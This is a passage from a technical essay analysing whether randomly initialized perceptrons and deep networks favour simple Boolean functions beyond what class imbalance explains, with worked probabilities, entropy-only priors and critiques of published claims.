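Max pooling or off-center data can create an imbalance in a network that would otherwise have none, while extra layers only amplify an existing one. This fits the correlation formula. In a ReLU network, the first hidden layer creates an imbalance and later layers amplify it.

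Depth can strengthen or weaken a tanh network's bias toward constant functions, depending on the sizes of its weights and threshold terms. With small weights and large threshold terms (the ordered regime), the correlation between activations for different inputs goes to 1 with depth. With large weights and small threshold terms (the chaotic regime), it settles at a lower value. When Mingard and colleagues sampled tanh networks in the ordered regime, constant functions became more likely with depth, as in ReLU networks. In the chaotic regime, where they used −1/+1 inputs and no threshold terms, the bias weakened with depth. In the limit of infinite depth, all functions that give opposite outputs to opposite inputs become equally likely, which removes any preference for structure as well as the preference for constants.

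The boundary between the regimes also depends on width. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) places it at a larger weight variance in finite-width networks than infinite-width theory does. A tanh network that infinite-width theory puts just inside the chaotic regime may therefore be in the ordered regime.

### Normalization

Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network. For each neuron, batch normalization subtracts the average over a batch of inputs and divides by the standard deviation. Layer normalization does the same for each input, across the neurons of a layer. RMSNorm, a version that requires less computation and is common in language models, rescales without subtracting an average.

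Luther and Seung found that batch normalization stops the varying part of the signal from shrinking with depth, because it subtracts each neuron's average and restores its spread at every layer. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that the result depends on the type of normalization and on whether it comes before or after the ReLU. Their theorems cover fully connected networks with random inputs.

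| Normalization | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | moderate imbalance that does not grow with depth | close to an even split |
| Layer | imbalance grows with depth, as without normalization | close to an even split |

Batch normalization before the ReLU removes the shift that earlier layers have built up, but the ReLU that follows creates a new one. The final layer therefore receives the shift from only one ReLU, however deep the network is, and the imbalance stays about the same as with a single hidden layer, at a γ of about 0.47. Putting the normalization after the ReLU removes this last shift too.

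Layer normalization before the ReLU has almost no effect on the balance. Each neuron has its own average over the data, some positive and some negative, and these cancel across a wide layer, so the layer's average that gets subtracted is roughly zero. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the length of an input's representation but not its direction, so correlations between inputs grow as they would without normalization. RMSNorm has the same effect in this position. After the ReLU, the layer's average is positive, so subtracting it matters, and RMSNorm would leave it in place.

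The predictions matched measurements on CIFAR10 closely. They were less accurate on MNIST, where many pixels have similar values in every image, but normalizing before the ReLU still gave more lopsided networks than normalizing after it. When Francazi and colleagues moved batch normalization from before to after the ReLUs in ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the untrained network's predictions became more balanced.

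Some architectures still make lopsided predictions despite their normalization layers. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that a newly initialized ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, gave one of the ten CIFAR10 classes an average probability close to 1. ResNets normally apply batch normalization before the ReLU, and the theory of fully connected networks predicts only a moderate imbalance for that order. Pooling may account for part of the difference. In the convolutional networks that Luther and Seung measured, global pooling, which combines values from all positions in an image, greatly increased the shared part of the signal. Connections that skip layers reduced it.

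*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that randomly initialized transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also systematically favor some outputs over others, and that weak traces of these preferences remain after training.

Bassi and colleagues found that the initial weight settings that make very deep networks easiest to train also give them a strong preference for one class, but training soon removes it. Designers therefore don't always have a reason to remove the imbalance themselves.

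## How much simplicity class imbalance can explain by itself

Depth, threshold terms and normalization all change P(t), the first factor of the prior. To see how much simplicity bias this factor could produce alone, keep it and make the second factor flat. The result is the entropy-only prior:

P(f) = P(t) / C(2ⁿ, t),

where C(2ⁿ, t) is the number of ways to place t ones in a table of 2ⁿ rows. A draw from this prior picks a class balance and then scatters the 1s at random. Swapping any two rows of a truth table leaves its probability unchanged.

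The table below gives the results for seven inputs when t is uniform. For a perceptron without a threshold term, t is uniform from 0 to 127. The table also includes t = 128, which makes the two outputs symmetric and gives each value of t a probability of 1/129.

| t | Functions with that t | Bits needed to name one of them | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 128 | 7 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
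| 8 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 40 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32 | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 100 | 5 × 10⁻³³ |
| 64 | 2.4 × 10³⁷ | 124 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

The third column is the base-2 logarithm of the second. It gives the number of bits needed to identify one function among all those with the same t, and stating t takes another 7 bits. Functions with few 1s therefore have short descriptions and high probabilities, although the prior does not depend on how the 1s are arranged. An evenly split function is about nine times less likely than it would be if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely.

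### Which measurements it would reproduce

These probabilities span 37 orders of magnitude, close to the 39 that Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated for their ReLU network. At both ends of the range, the entropy-only prior is within a factor of ten of their Zipf law. A range this large is therefore not evidence of a preference for structure.

Even the entropy-only prior roughly follows the Zipf law. Its probabilities fall in steps, with the two constants ranked first, then the 256 functions that differ from a constant on one row, then the 16,256 that differ on two. At the end of each early step, rank times probability is about 0.016, while under the Zipf law this product is 0.011 at every rank. The prior's probabilities are below the Zipf curve at the start of each early step and above it near the bottom of the ranking, but they never differ from it by more than a factor of about 60.

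If the second factor is flat, all 256 functions on the second step have the same probability, and those on the third are about 64 times less likely. A measured curve that falls smoothly through these ranks would count against a flat second factor. Rank curves otherwise reveal little about that factor. Mingard and colleagues found nearly identical curves for perceptrons with Gaussian and uniform weights, although the two weight distributions divide the probability differently among functions with the same t. They suggest that the entropy bias mainly determines the shape of the curve.

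The coding-theorem bound cannot settle the question either, because any prior that a short program can compute satisfies it, including this one. The function that copies the last input bit would have a probability far below the bound.

Checking whether the same function is drawn more than once is a much sharper test. In 10⁸ draws from the entropy-only prior, about 775,000 functions would be evenly split, and the chance that any two of them would be the same is about 10⁻²⁶. If a network that can compute nearly all functions produced the same evenly split function twice, that would all but rule out a flat second factor. This test does not work for a perceptron, which can compute so few functions that repeats are unsurprising. For a perceptron, the null model has to spread the probability at each t evenly over only the functions the perceptron can compute.

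### Short formulas from class balance alone

Mingard and colleagues also prove a bias toward short formulas in the perceptron, and the proof uses only the first factor. It rests on their limit on formula length, K. For any non-constant function, a tighter version than the one given earlier is

K ≤ n × min(t, 2ⁿ − t) − 1.

The formula behind this limit lists the t inputs that give the output 1. Each input becomes a clause of n variables, some of them negated, joined by n − 1 "ands". Joining the t clauses takes t − 1 "ors", so the formula has nt − 1 connectives in total. When most outputs are 1, a similar formula lists the inputs that give 0 instead.

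For seven inputs, the limit is 6 connectives at t = 1, 55 at t = 8, 223 at t = 32 and 447 at t = 64. The last two limits are uninformative, because every function of seven bits has a formula with at most 189 connectives. We can build this formula by picking a bit x and writing the function as "x and g, or not-x and h", where g and h depend only on the other six bits, then splitting g and h in the same way until each piece depends on a single bit. This takes 63 splits, and each adds three connectives. Mingard and colleagues use the same construction for a second bound but count only two connectives per split. The limit based on t is lower than 189 only when t is at most 27 or at least 101.

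Even at those values, the limit is usually weak. Counting the possible short formulas shows that more than 99% of seven-bit functions need at least 16 connectives. The limit guarantees fewer than 16 only for functions that differ from a constant on one or two rows.

By combining a looser version of the limit with a uniform t, Mingard and colleagues derive

P(K ≥ k) < 1 − k / (n 2ⁿ).

For seven inputs and k = 16, this means at least 1.8% of random perceptrons compute a function with fewer than 16 connectives. If all functions were equally likely, fewer than 0.1% would. The paper's comparison with that flat prior makes the difference look larger at intermediate k because it assumes each connective adds about one bit of description.

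Mingard and colleagues state that this bias follows "from entropy bias alone". The same inequality holds for an entropy-only prior with the same P(t), so the critics are right that this argument proves a preference for short formulas but not for structure.

### Simple functions and simple draws

Mingard and colleagues conclude from the inequality that the perceptron is much more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. This is true of a typical simple function compared with a typical complex one, but not of all simple functions together compared with all complex ones, because there are so many more complex functions.

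With t uniform, the average entropy is the area under the entropy curve, which gives the same figure as for the random perceptron:

∫₀¹ H(p) dp = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72.

Once t is known, specifying a function drawn from the entropy-only prior takes 88 bits on average, and half of all draws take 100 bits or more. Other descriptions would rarely be shorter, because there are far fewer short programs than functions. Fewer than one in a million evenly split functions has a description of 100 bits or less.

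A simple model shows when one effect outweighs the other. Suppose there are about 2^K functions with descriptions of K bits, and each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK). The total probability at complexity K is then proportional to

2^((1 − a)K).

If a is between 0 and 1, any simple function is more likely than any complex one, but most draws are complex. If a is 1, all levels of complexity are equally likely. Most draws are simple only if a is above 1.

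Tanh networks in the chaotic regime behave much like the case where a is below 1. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports 10⁸ random draws of ten-layer networks with seven inputs. In this regime, simpler functions are still individually more likely, but complex functions are so much more numerous that they make up most of the draws.

Learning depends more on the prior probability of the target function than on the complexity of a typical draw from the prior. Each training label rules out about half of the complex functions unrelated to the target, so after 64 labels these functions keep only about one part in 10¹⁹ of their original probability. A target with a prior probability of one in a million would easily outweigh them, even if nearly every draw from the prior were complex.

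### What examples teach under this prior

Now suppose a learner starts from the entropy-only prior with t uniform, sees the outputs for m inputs, and discards every function that disagrees with them. If k of the outputs were 1, the probability that any particular unseen input gives a 1 is

(k + 1) / (m + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Laplace used to calculate the odds that the sun would rise again. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the version for a finite population to Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. They considered tickets drawn without replacement from an urn in which every possible number of white tickets was equally likely. The rows of a truth table correspond to the tickets, and the answer does not depend on how many tickets the urn holds.

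Zabell explains this by showing that a second procedure gives the same distribution. It picks a number p uniformly between 0 and 1, then fills in each row by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. Every t is again equally likely, and so are all arrangements with the same t. The examples help the learner estimate p, but the rows are independent once p is fixed, so nothing about an unseen input, such as its similarity to a training input, can change the prediction.

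For example, suppose the target copies the last bit and 32 of the 64 training examples are 1s. The predicted probability of a 1 is 33/66 for every unseen row, so the learner can only guess. If the target instead has eight 1s, four of them in the training set, the predicted probability is 5/66 for every unseen row. Always answering 0 is then correct on 60 of the 64 unseen rows (94%), but it misses all four remaining 1s.

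After 64 examples, a learner that always guesses the more probable label is right on about 75% of unseen rows, averaged over targets drawn from this prior. Class imbalance can therefore produce fairly good accuracy on lopsided targets, but it cannot explain better-than-chance accuracy on evenly split ones. This makes experiments on balanced targets especially important.

The coin procedure also gives the probability of an entire set of labels:

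P(labels) = 1 / ((m + 1) × C(m, k)).

The entropy-only prior gives 64 labels that are all 0 a probability of 1/65. It gives one particular evenly split set of 64 labels a probability of about 2^(−66.7), which is less than the 2^(−64) that fair coin flips would give. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Mingard and colleagues discuss in an appendix, limit a learner's expected error more tightly when its prior gives the training labels a higher probability. On balanced labels, such a bound would give no useful guarantee for the entropy-only prior, because that prior gives them a lower probability than a coin-flip prior, which learns nothing.

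Even a constant target is hard to identify with certainty. After the learner sees 64 zeros, the probability that all 128 outputs are 0 is only 65/129, or about one half. The learner predicts each remaining row correctly with high confidence, but with 64 rows left, at least one exception is still quite likely.

Changing P(t) changes these numbers, but every unseen input still has the same predicted probability of a 1, because all arrangements with the same t are equally likely. Making the network deeper, for instance, could change how quickly a learner of this kind assigns high probability to one label dominating, but could never make it predict different probabilities for two unseen inputs.

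### When rows have coordinates

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the same prior decades earlier, while trying to build a logic of inductive reasoning. He called it c*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* uses an example of four objects that each have or lack one property. This gives 16 possible worlds, just as a truth table for two input bits gives 16 functions. Carnap's measure gives each possible count of objects with the property the same probability, then divides it evenly among the worlds with that count. The two worlds where all or none of the objects have the property get 1/5 each, each world with one exception gets 1/20, and each evenly split world gets 1/30.

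Carnap saw this as a formal replacement for the old principle that nature is uniform. But c* measures uniformity only by counting, so it gives the same probability to an orderly alternation and a random scatter with equal counts. Carnap limited the symmetry to objects that differ only in name. He did not require it in what he called coordinate languages, where objects' names follow an underlying mathematical structure. The rows of a truth table have such a structure, because each row's name is its input, and some inputs share more bits than others.

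A small departure from the symmetry is enough to allow learning about unseen rows. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (Huttegger, 2016) describes Bruno de Finetti's partial exchangeability, in which observations are interchangeable within a type but not across types. De Finetti's examples include tosses of two different coins. In a truth table, one coin could determine the outputs for rows whose last bit is 0 and another the outputs for rows whose last bit is 1, each with its own unknown p.

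Suppose the target again copies the last bit, and the learner has seen 32 rows that end in 1 and 32 that end in 0. The rule of succession now applies to each group separately. It gives an unseen row a 33/34 probability of being labeled 1 if the row ends in 1, and a 1/34 probability if it ends in 0. The probability of the 64 training labels rises from 2^(−66.7) to 1/1,089. The target's class balance has not changed, so the whole improvement comes from a prior that distinguishes between inputs.

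### The no-free-lunch condition

Entropy-only priors are also exactly the priors under which a no-free-lunch theorem holds for search. No-free-lunch theorems state that, averaged over a suitable set of problems, no method outperforms any other. The original theorem for search assumed that all functions were equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended it to unequal probabilities. They proved that all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions have the same probability whenever each output appears the same number of times in both. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls such a distribution block uniform. Two Boolean functions meet this condition when they have the same t, so a block-uniform distribution over Boolean functions is an entropy-only prior, whatever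 its P(t).

The theorem covers methods that choose inputs one at a time, see each output before choosing the next, and never repeat an input. It holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the sequence of outputs, such as the number of tries needed to find the first 1. Averaged over all seven-bit functions with eight 1s, every method needs 129/9, or about 14, tries. This agrees with the rule of succession, under which every unseen input is equally likely to give a 1, so no choice of the next input is better than another.

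To prove the "only if" half, suppose two functions f and g have the same t but different probabilities. Since g is a rearrangement of f, two searches can visit the inputs in different orders and get the same sequence of outputs, the first from f and the second from g. Under a measure that rewards only that full sequence, the search that gets it from the more likely function has the higher expected score.

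The theorem does not cover label prediction. Prediction methods do differ under the same prior, since guessing the majority label beats guessing the minority label. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains a separate theorem for classification, under which no classifier beats random guessing on average if all ways of labeling the inputs are equally likely. They are not equally likely under an entropy-only prior with a uniform t, so base rates are still worth learning.

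Igel and Toussaint also show that the condition fails easily. For example, a distribution violates it by giving equal probability to every Boolean function except those with the maximum number of local minima, which are inputs whose output is lower than that of every input one bit away. This excludes functions like parity but keeps other evenly split functions. A randomly chosen distribution over functions satisfies the condition with probability zero.

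A real network is therefore very unlikely to have an exactly flat second factor, so finding some bias at fixed balance would prove little. The size of that bias matters more. Suppose the target function copies the last bit, the 64 training labels are evenly split, and the rest of the prior stays entropy-only. For the target to hold half of the probability left on functions that fit those labels, its prior probability must be about 2^(−66.7), or 8 × 10⁻²¹. That is 2.6 × 10¹⁹ times its value under the entropy-only prior, but still so small that the function would almost certainly not appear in 10¹⁰ random draws.

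## What remains in a perceptron when class balance is fixed

Fixed-balance bias is easiest to measure in a random perceptron without a threshold term, because some of the function probabilities can be calculated exactly using geometry. The bias favors a function if that function's probability is above the average for functions with the same t that the perceptron can compute.

### Six evenly split functions of three bits

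With three 0/1 inputs, a perceptron can compute six functions with t = 4. Which one it computes depends on whether the largest weight, ignoring signs, exceeds the other two combined.

Suppose one weight is larger in magnitude than the other two combined. Then t, the number of inputs mapped to 1, is 4 only when that weight is positive and the other two are negative, and the perceptron copies that weight's input. If no weight is that large, t is 4 only when the weight with the largest magnitude is negative and the other two are positive. The perceptron then negates that weight's input and takes a majority vote of the three bits. Any of the three weights can be the largest, so there are three single-input functions, which need no connectives, and three majority votes, which need four each.

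Suppose the weights are uniform between −1 and 1. The chance that a particular weight is larger in size than the other two combined is

∫₀¹ (x²/2) dx = 1/6.

Each of the three single-input functions therefore gets 1/6 of the probability at t = 4. The three majority votes share the remaining half equally, so they also get 1/6 each, and the prior favors none of the six functions at this class balance.

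With independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, every direction in the space of weights is equally likely, so the same chance is a ratio of solid angles:

(4/π) arctan(3 − 2√2) ≈ 0.216.

Each majority vote has a probability of about 0.117, so under Gaussian weights each single-input function is about 1.85 times as likely as each majority vote. Uniform weights give majority votes extra probability because they fill a cube, which extends further toward its corners, where all the weights are about the same size, than toward the centers of its faces, where one weight dominates.

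Other weight distributions can strengthen the bias or reverse it. The table includes Laplace weights, whose density falls exponentially with distance from zero, and weights of random sign with magnitudes between 1 and 2.

| Weights | Each single-input function | Each majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Gaussian | 0.216 | 0.117 |
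| Laplace | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In the top row, no weight can exceed the sum of two others, so the perceptron never copies an input. All four distributions give the same P(t), so the choice among them affects only the fixed-balance bias.

### The advantage grows with the number of inputs

For n inputs, a perceptron copies the last bit when the other weights are negative and all the weights add up to more than zero. With uniform weights, Mingard and colleagues calculate the probability as

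P(copy the last bit) = 2⁻ⁿ / n!.

At n = 5, a single-input function has 1/120 of the total probability at t = 16, where the outputs are evenly split. They found 370 evenly split functions in 10¹⁰ draws, so a single-input function is 3.08 times as likely as the average one. In their simulations with Gaussian weights, it is about 10 times as likely.

They warned that 370 might be too low because sampling can miss rare functions, but the count is exact. By the ranking argument, a function is evenly split exactly when the input of all 1s has the smallest weighted sum of any input that gets the output 1. The function's region of weight space therefore borders the plane on which the weights add up to zero. On that plane, the remaining boundaries are the same as those for a perceptron with one fewer input, so the number of evenly split functions a perceptron can compute on n bits equals the total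 number of functions it can compute on n − 1 bits. Anthony lists 370 functions for four inputs and 1,066,044 for six, so a seven-input perceptron can compute 1,066,044 evenly split functions.

These counts give the advantage of a single-input function at each size. The Gaussian column comes from numerical integration.

| Inputs | Evenly split functions | Single-input function against the average, uniform weights | Same, Gaussian weights |
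|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 370 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 6 | 11,292 | 16 | 106 |
| 7 | 1,066,044 | 212 | about 3,000 |

Even uniform weights, which show no bias with three inputs, favor copying an input by a factor of 212 with seven. The single-input functions' share of the evenly split probability falls as n grows, but the average function's share falls much faster because the number of functions grows so quickly.

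Uniform weights still don't favor single-input functions over majority votes. With seven inputs, there are 35 evenly split majority votes in which three of the bits are negated. Each has 1/5,040 of the probability at t = 64, exactly the same as copying the last bit. Formula length doesn't explain the tie, because any formula for one of these votes must mention all seven inputs. But both kinds are easy to state in words, and both are 212 times as likely as the average function.

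### Samples of seven-input perceptrons

Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ seven-input perceptrons with Gaussian weights, grouped the resulting functions by class balance, and ranked the functions within the t = 47 and t = 64 groups by frequency. In both groups the probabilities were very uneven. The seven most common functions at t = 64 were the seven single-input functions. They were more common than any function at t = 47, but much less common than the most common functions overall.

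Sampling noise cannot explain the top of the ranking at t = 64. About 780,000 of the draws would be evenly split, fewer than one for each function the perceptron can compute. If those functions were all equally likely, the most frequent would appear about eight times, but with Gaussian weights, each single-input function should appear about 2,200 times.

The same team plotted probability against Lempel-Ziv complexity at several class balances, including t = 9, 16, 41 and 64. At the larger values of t, simpler functions tended to be more likely. The plots leave out functions that appeared only once or twice, which removes most of the evenly split ones. The plots are therefore good evidence that the most likely functions are simple, but they show little about how probability varies among the rest.

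Both complexity and probability covered a wider range at t = 16 and t = 64 than at t = 9 and t = 41, because t limits how many input bits a function can ignore. If a function ignores one bit, its outputs come in matching pairs, so t is even. More generally, if it uses only k of the seven bits, t is a multiple of 2^(7−k). One bit is therefore enough for t = 64, and three are enough for t = 16. A function with an odd t, such as 9, 41 or 47, must use all seven bits, which rules out the most repetitive strings.

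One repetitive string at t = 16 is 01000000 repeated sixteen times, which represents the function that outputs 1 only when the last input bit is 1 and the two before it are 0. Mingard and colleagues give 00010001... as their example, but that pattern has 32 ones instead of 16. A perceptron without a threshold term also cannot compute it, because two of the weights would each have to be negative while their sum was positive.

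Repeating the experiment with uniform weights made the simplest evenly split functions less likely and weakened the simplicity bias slightly. This is consistent with the exact figures, in which the function that copies the last bit is about 14 times less likely with uniform weights than with Gaussian ones.

Mingard and colleagues also argue for a strong bias within each class balance by fixing some input bits at 0, but this argument is less informative. On the rows where those bits are 0, the perceptron acts as a smaller perceptron on the remaining bits, so every possible number of 1s among those rows' outputs is equally likely. For example, the 64 rows that end in 0 all get the output 0 with probability 1/64. The entropy-only prior with t uniform from 0 to 128 gives almost the same probability, 1/65. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that entropy bias may account for much of the effect.

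### A perceptron with no entropy bias

With no threshold term, coding the inputs as −1 and +1 removes this difficulty, since every function the perceptron computes is then evenly split.

With three inputs, the perceptron can compute 14 functions. If one weight is larger in absolute value than the other two combined, the perceptron copies or flips that input, which gives six functions. Otherwise it takes a majority vote in which any of the inputs may be negated, which gives eight.

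| Weights | Each single-input or flipped-input function | Each majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Gaussian | 0.108 | 0.044 |

The simpler functions now have an advantage even with uniform weights, of 4 to 3. With Gaussian weights it is about 2.5 to 1.

Larger perceptrons are easier to analyze using only the inputs whose last bit is +1. These inputs determine the whole function, because flipping every bit of an input always flips the output. The last weight adds the same amount to each of their weighted sums, so it acts as a threshold term. A −1/+1 perceptron with seven inputs can therefore compute as many functions as a six-input perceptron with a threshold term. Anthony gives this number as 15,028,134. With uniform weights, the function that copies the last bit has a probability of 1/10,080, about 1,500 times the average across these functions. With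 Gaussian weights, its probability is about 21,000 times the average.

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern by sampling. With five inputs and Gaussian weights, they could find every function, and the probabilities were clearly unequal. For −1/+1 inputs, functions with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity were again more likely.

The perceptron with fixed class balance is the clearest evidence against the strict form of the critics' objection. It never computes a constant or nearly constant function, yet it still favors functions with short descriptions. But the mechanism is ordinary, because random weights are sometimes so unequal that one outweighs all the rest combined, and the output then depends on only one input.

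### Why simple functions might occupy more weight space

Mingard and colleagues propose a more general explanation. The weights that produce a given function fill a cone with its tip at zero, like the wedges for two inputs. With Gaussian weights, the function's probability is the cone's share of all directions. Each flat face of the cone corresponds to an inequality that the weights must satisfy. They suggest that complex functions require more inequalities, or more complicated ones, and so have smaller cones.

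They divide the inequalities into three types: those that fix the sign of one weight, compare the sizes of two weights, or involve three or more weights. They expect the third type to account for the difference. Symmetry gives some support to this idea, because if swapping two inputs leaves a function unchanged, the swap must also leave the function's set of inequalities unchanged. A highly symmetric function therefore has a fairly simple set. For example, copying the last of seven bits requires only that the first six weights be negative and that all seven add up to more than zero.

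Part of this is proved. Every function has exactly one cone, and a minimal list of inequalities identifies it. Mingard and colleagues worked out these lists by hand for small t and found that they became more varied as t increased. They also showed that some functions need only one inequality involving many weights, although their construction works only for t up to n.

They also claim that some function of n bits needs n − 2 many-weight inequalities, but the proof has a gap. It uses a list of inequalities in which w₁, w₁ + w₂, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ and so on alternate in sign, and more than one function can satisfy that list. For three inputs, the weights (1, −2, 1.5) and (1, −2, 5) both satisfy it but give different outputs on 011. The claim itself is true for three and four inputs.

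The link to probability is a conjecture. Mingard and colleagues suggest that with Gaussian weights, functions with more many-weight inequalities tend to be less likely, and that this would explain the bias within each class balance. The three-bit example shows that a count of inequalities cannot be the whole explanation:

| Function | Inequalities |
|---|---|
| Copy the third bit | w₁ < 0, w₂ < 0, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0 |
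| Majority vote with the third bit negated | w₁ + w₃ < 0, w₂ + w₃ < 0, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > 0 |

Each function requires three inequalities, exactly one of which involves more than two weights. With Gaussian weights, copying is still 1.85 times as likely as the other function, because the faces of its cone of weights meet at wider angles.

A function that takes more inequalities to define can even have a wider cone. For perceptrons with threshold terms, Anthony proves that the number of inequalities equals the number of inputs whose output could be changed alone to give another function that a perceptron can compute. Constant functions have the maximum, 2ⁿ, because changing any single output gives such a function. With two inputs, copying a bit takes four inequalities and "first bit and second bit" takes three. In the seven-input −1/+1 perceptron, copying the last bit takes 64 because its cone is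 wide enough to touch many boundaries, while the average function takes about nine.

Evidence for simplicity bias has to come from which functions get the large cones, because unequal cones, and therefore uneven probabilities, are to be expected even when the inputs have no regular arrangement. In *Multifractal Analysis of the Coupling Space of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Engel and Weigt (1995) studied perceptrons that label randomly chosen −1/+1 inputs. Each possible list of labels has its own cone in weight space, and the random orientation of the boundaries makes the cones differ greatly in size. They calculated the distribution of sizes for very large perceptrons whose weights are all −1 or +1, checked it by exact enumeration with up to 30 inputs, and reported similar results for continuous weights.

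### Weighing the two biases

For seven 0/1 inputs and uniform weights, the constant function is about 1.07 million times as likely as an average evenly split function. Copying a bit is 212 times as likely as that average, but the constant is 5,040 times as likely as copying, although both are trivial to describe. With Gaussian weights, copying a bit is about 3,000 times as likely as the average, and the constant is about 360 times as likely as copying. On a logarithmic scale, copying a bit therefore covers a little over a third of the gap between the average and the constant with uniform weights, and more than half with Gaussian weights.

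Entropy can also outweigh simplicity. The function that outputs 1 only on 0000001 needs six connectives, but it is 720 times as likely as the function that copies the last bit when the weights are uniform, and about 50 times as likely when they are Gaussian. The function whose string is 01000000 repeated needs two connectives, but with uniform weights it is twice as likely as the one that copies the last bit.

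The seven single-input functions are favored, but together they account for only about 2% of evenly split draws with Gaussian weights and 0.14% with uniform weights.

Mingard and colleagues later contrasted quantum neural networks, which under several input codings favor functions that give most inputs the same output, with deep networks, whose bias is much richer. The 0/1 perceptron is not quite as limited as those quantum networks, since its bias remains large when class balance is fixed, but the size of that bias depends on an arbitrary choice of weight distribution.

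Simple functions with low probability are also common in other systems. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes them as a weakness of the coding-theorem bound. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) use a counting argument to show that outputs far below the bound can come only from unusually regular inputs to the map. For a perceptron, the inputs to the map are its weights. They tested this on a seven-input perceptron with a threshold term, storing each of the eight parameters in three bits and trying all 2²⁴ settings. The overall simplicity bias remained despite this coarse rounding, but accounting for the complexity of the weights improved the predictions less than it did for the other two maps they tested.

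To show how a simple function can be unlikely, Dingle and colleagues compare two functions that each output 1 on only two inputs. The first outputs 1 on 1000000 and 0100000, and the second on 1000000 and 0111111. They argue that the second is much less likely because 0111111 shares bits with many other inputs, so its weighted sum is correlated with theirs. The correlation is real, but a perceptron can compute neither function, even with a threshold term. In the first function, 1000000 and 0100000 together contain the same bits as 1100000 and 0000000, so the two pairs have the same total weighted sum. That total would have to be above twice the threshold for the first pair, where both outputs are 1, but not for the second, where both are 0. The same argument rules out the second function, with 1111111 and 0000000 as the pair where both outputs are 0.

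This argument also rules out parity, which gives a 1 to 1000000 and 0100000 and a 0 to 1100000 and 0000000. A perceptron therefore gives parity zero probability under any weight distribution. Parity has a short description, so this is a clear counterexample to a general preference for short descriptions. But it does not show that random weights disfavor parity in networks that can compute it.

Most of the perceptron's preference for structure over random tables also comes from the limits on what it can compute. It can compute only 1,066,044 of the 2.4 × 10³⁷ evenly split functions of seven bits. Identifying one of those it can compute takes about 20 bits, compared with 124 for an arbitrary evenly split table. Even if all the functions it can compute were equally likely, every evenly split draw would have a fairly short description, because a perceptron with seven weights cannot produce a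 typical random table.

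## What remains in deep networks when class balance is fixed

A perceptron favors structured functions partly because it can compute few others. Hidden layers remove that limit. Mingard and colleagues show that a single hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons with threshold terms can compute every Boolean function of seven bits. If such a network still favors some arrangements of 1s and 0s over others with the same class balance, limited capacity cannot be the reason.

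Sampling is a poor way to test whether deep networks still favor structured functions when class balance is fixed, because there are 2.4 × 10³⁷ evenly split functions and nearly all of them are too rare to appear even once. For very wide networks, a calculation on pairs of inputs works better.

### A test on pairs of inputs

Swapping rows leaves an entropy-only prior unchanged, so under that prior every pair of different inputs is equally likely to share a label. If inputs that differ in one bit share a label more often than inputs that differ in five, the second factor of the prior is not flat.

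In the limit of infinite width, equal agreement across all pairs of inputs is sufficient as well as necessary for an entropy-only prior. A network's outputs before thresholding are then jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so the correlations between its outputs on pairs of inputs determine the whole prior. If all pairs agreed equally often, these correlations would all be equal and the prior would be exactly entropy-only.

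In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, seven input bits coded as −1 and +1, and no threshold terms, two inputs that differ in d bits have a correlation of 1 − 2d/7. If they differ in one bit, the correlation is 5/7, which the ReLU layer raises to 0.76. Two outputs with that correlation have the same sign 78% of the time. Agreement falls as more bits differ, to 69% at two flips, 63% at three, 58% at four, 54% at five, 51% at six and 50% for opposite inputs.

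The average over all pairs is 61%, and it depends only on P(t) because t determines how many pairs of rows agree. An entropy-only prior with the same P(t) would give 61% at every distance, so this network clearly fails the test.

If all functions were equally likely, neighboring inputs would get different labels half the time. Class imbalance alone lowers this to 39%, and the actual figure is 22%. About 11 points of the drop come from imbalance and about 16 from the way the network arranges its outputs.

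With only two input bits, the effect on individual functions can also be calculated. Six functions are evenly split between 0 and 1: four single-input functions, which copy or flip one bit, plus parity and its negation. The network gives the same output 60.3% of the time for inputs that differ in one bit, and 50% of the time for inputs that differ in both. Counting which functions agree on which pairs of inputs shows that each single-input function must be more likely than parity by half the difference between these rates, or about 5.2 percentage points. Numerical integration gives probabilities of roughly 6.8% for each single-input function and 1.7% for parity. The network is thus about four times as likely to copy a given bit as to compute parity, although the two functions have the same entropy.

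### Why great depth removes the structure

The earlier results on depth concerned P(t). Repeating the pair calculation layer by layer shows how depth affects the second factor. The table gives the chance that two seven-bit inputs get the same label, again for very wide ReLU networks without threshold terms.

| Hidden layers | One flip apart | Three flips apart | Opposite inputs | Average over all pairs |
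|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 55% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 78% | 63% | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 79% | 68% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

All the columns rise, but distant pairs catch up with close ones. The reason lies in how the angle θ between two inputs' representations shrinks. The ReLU formula can be rewritten as

cos θ' = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

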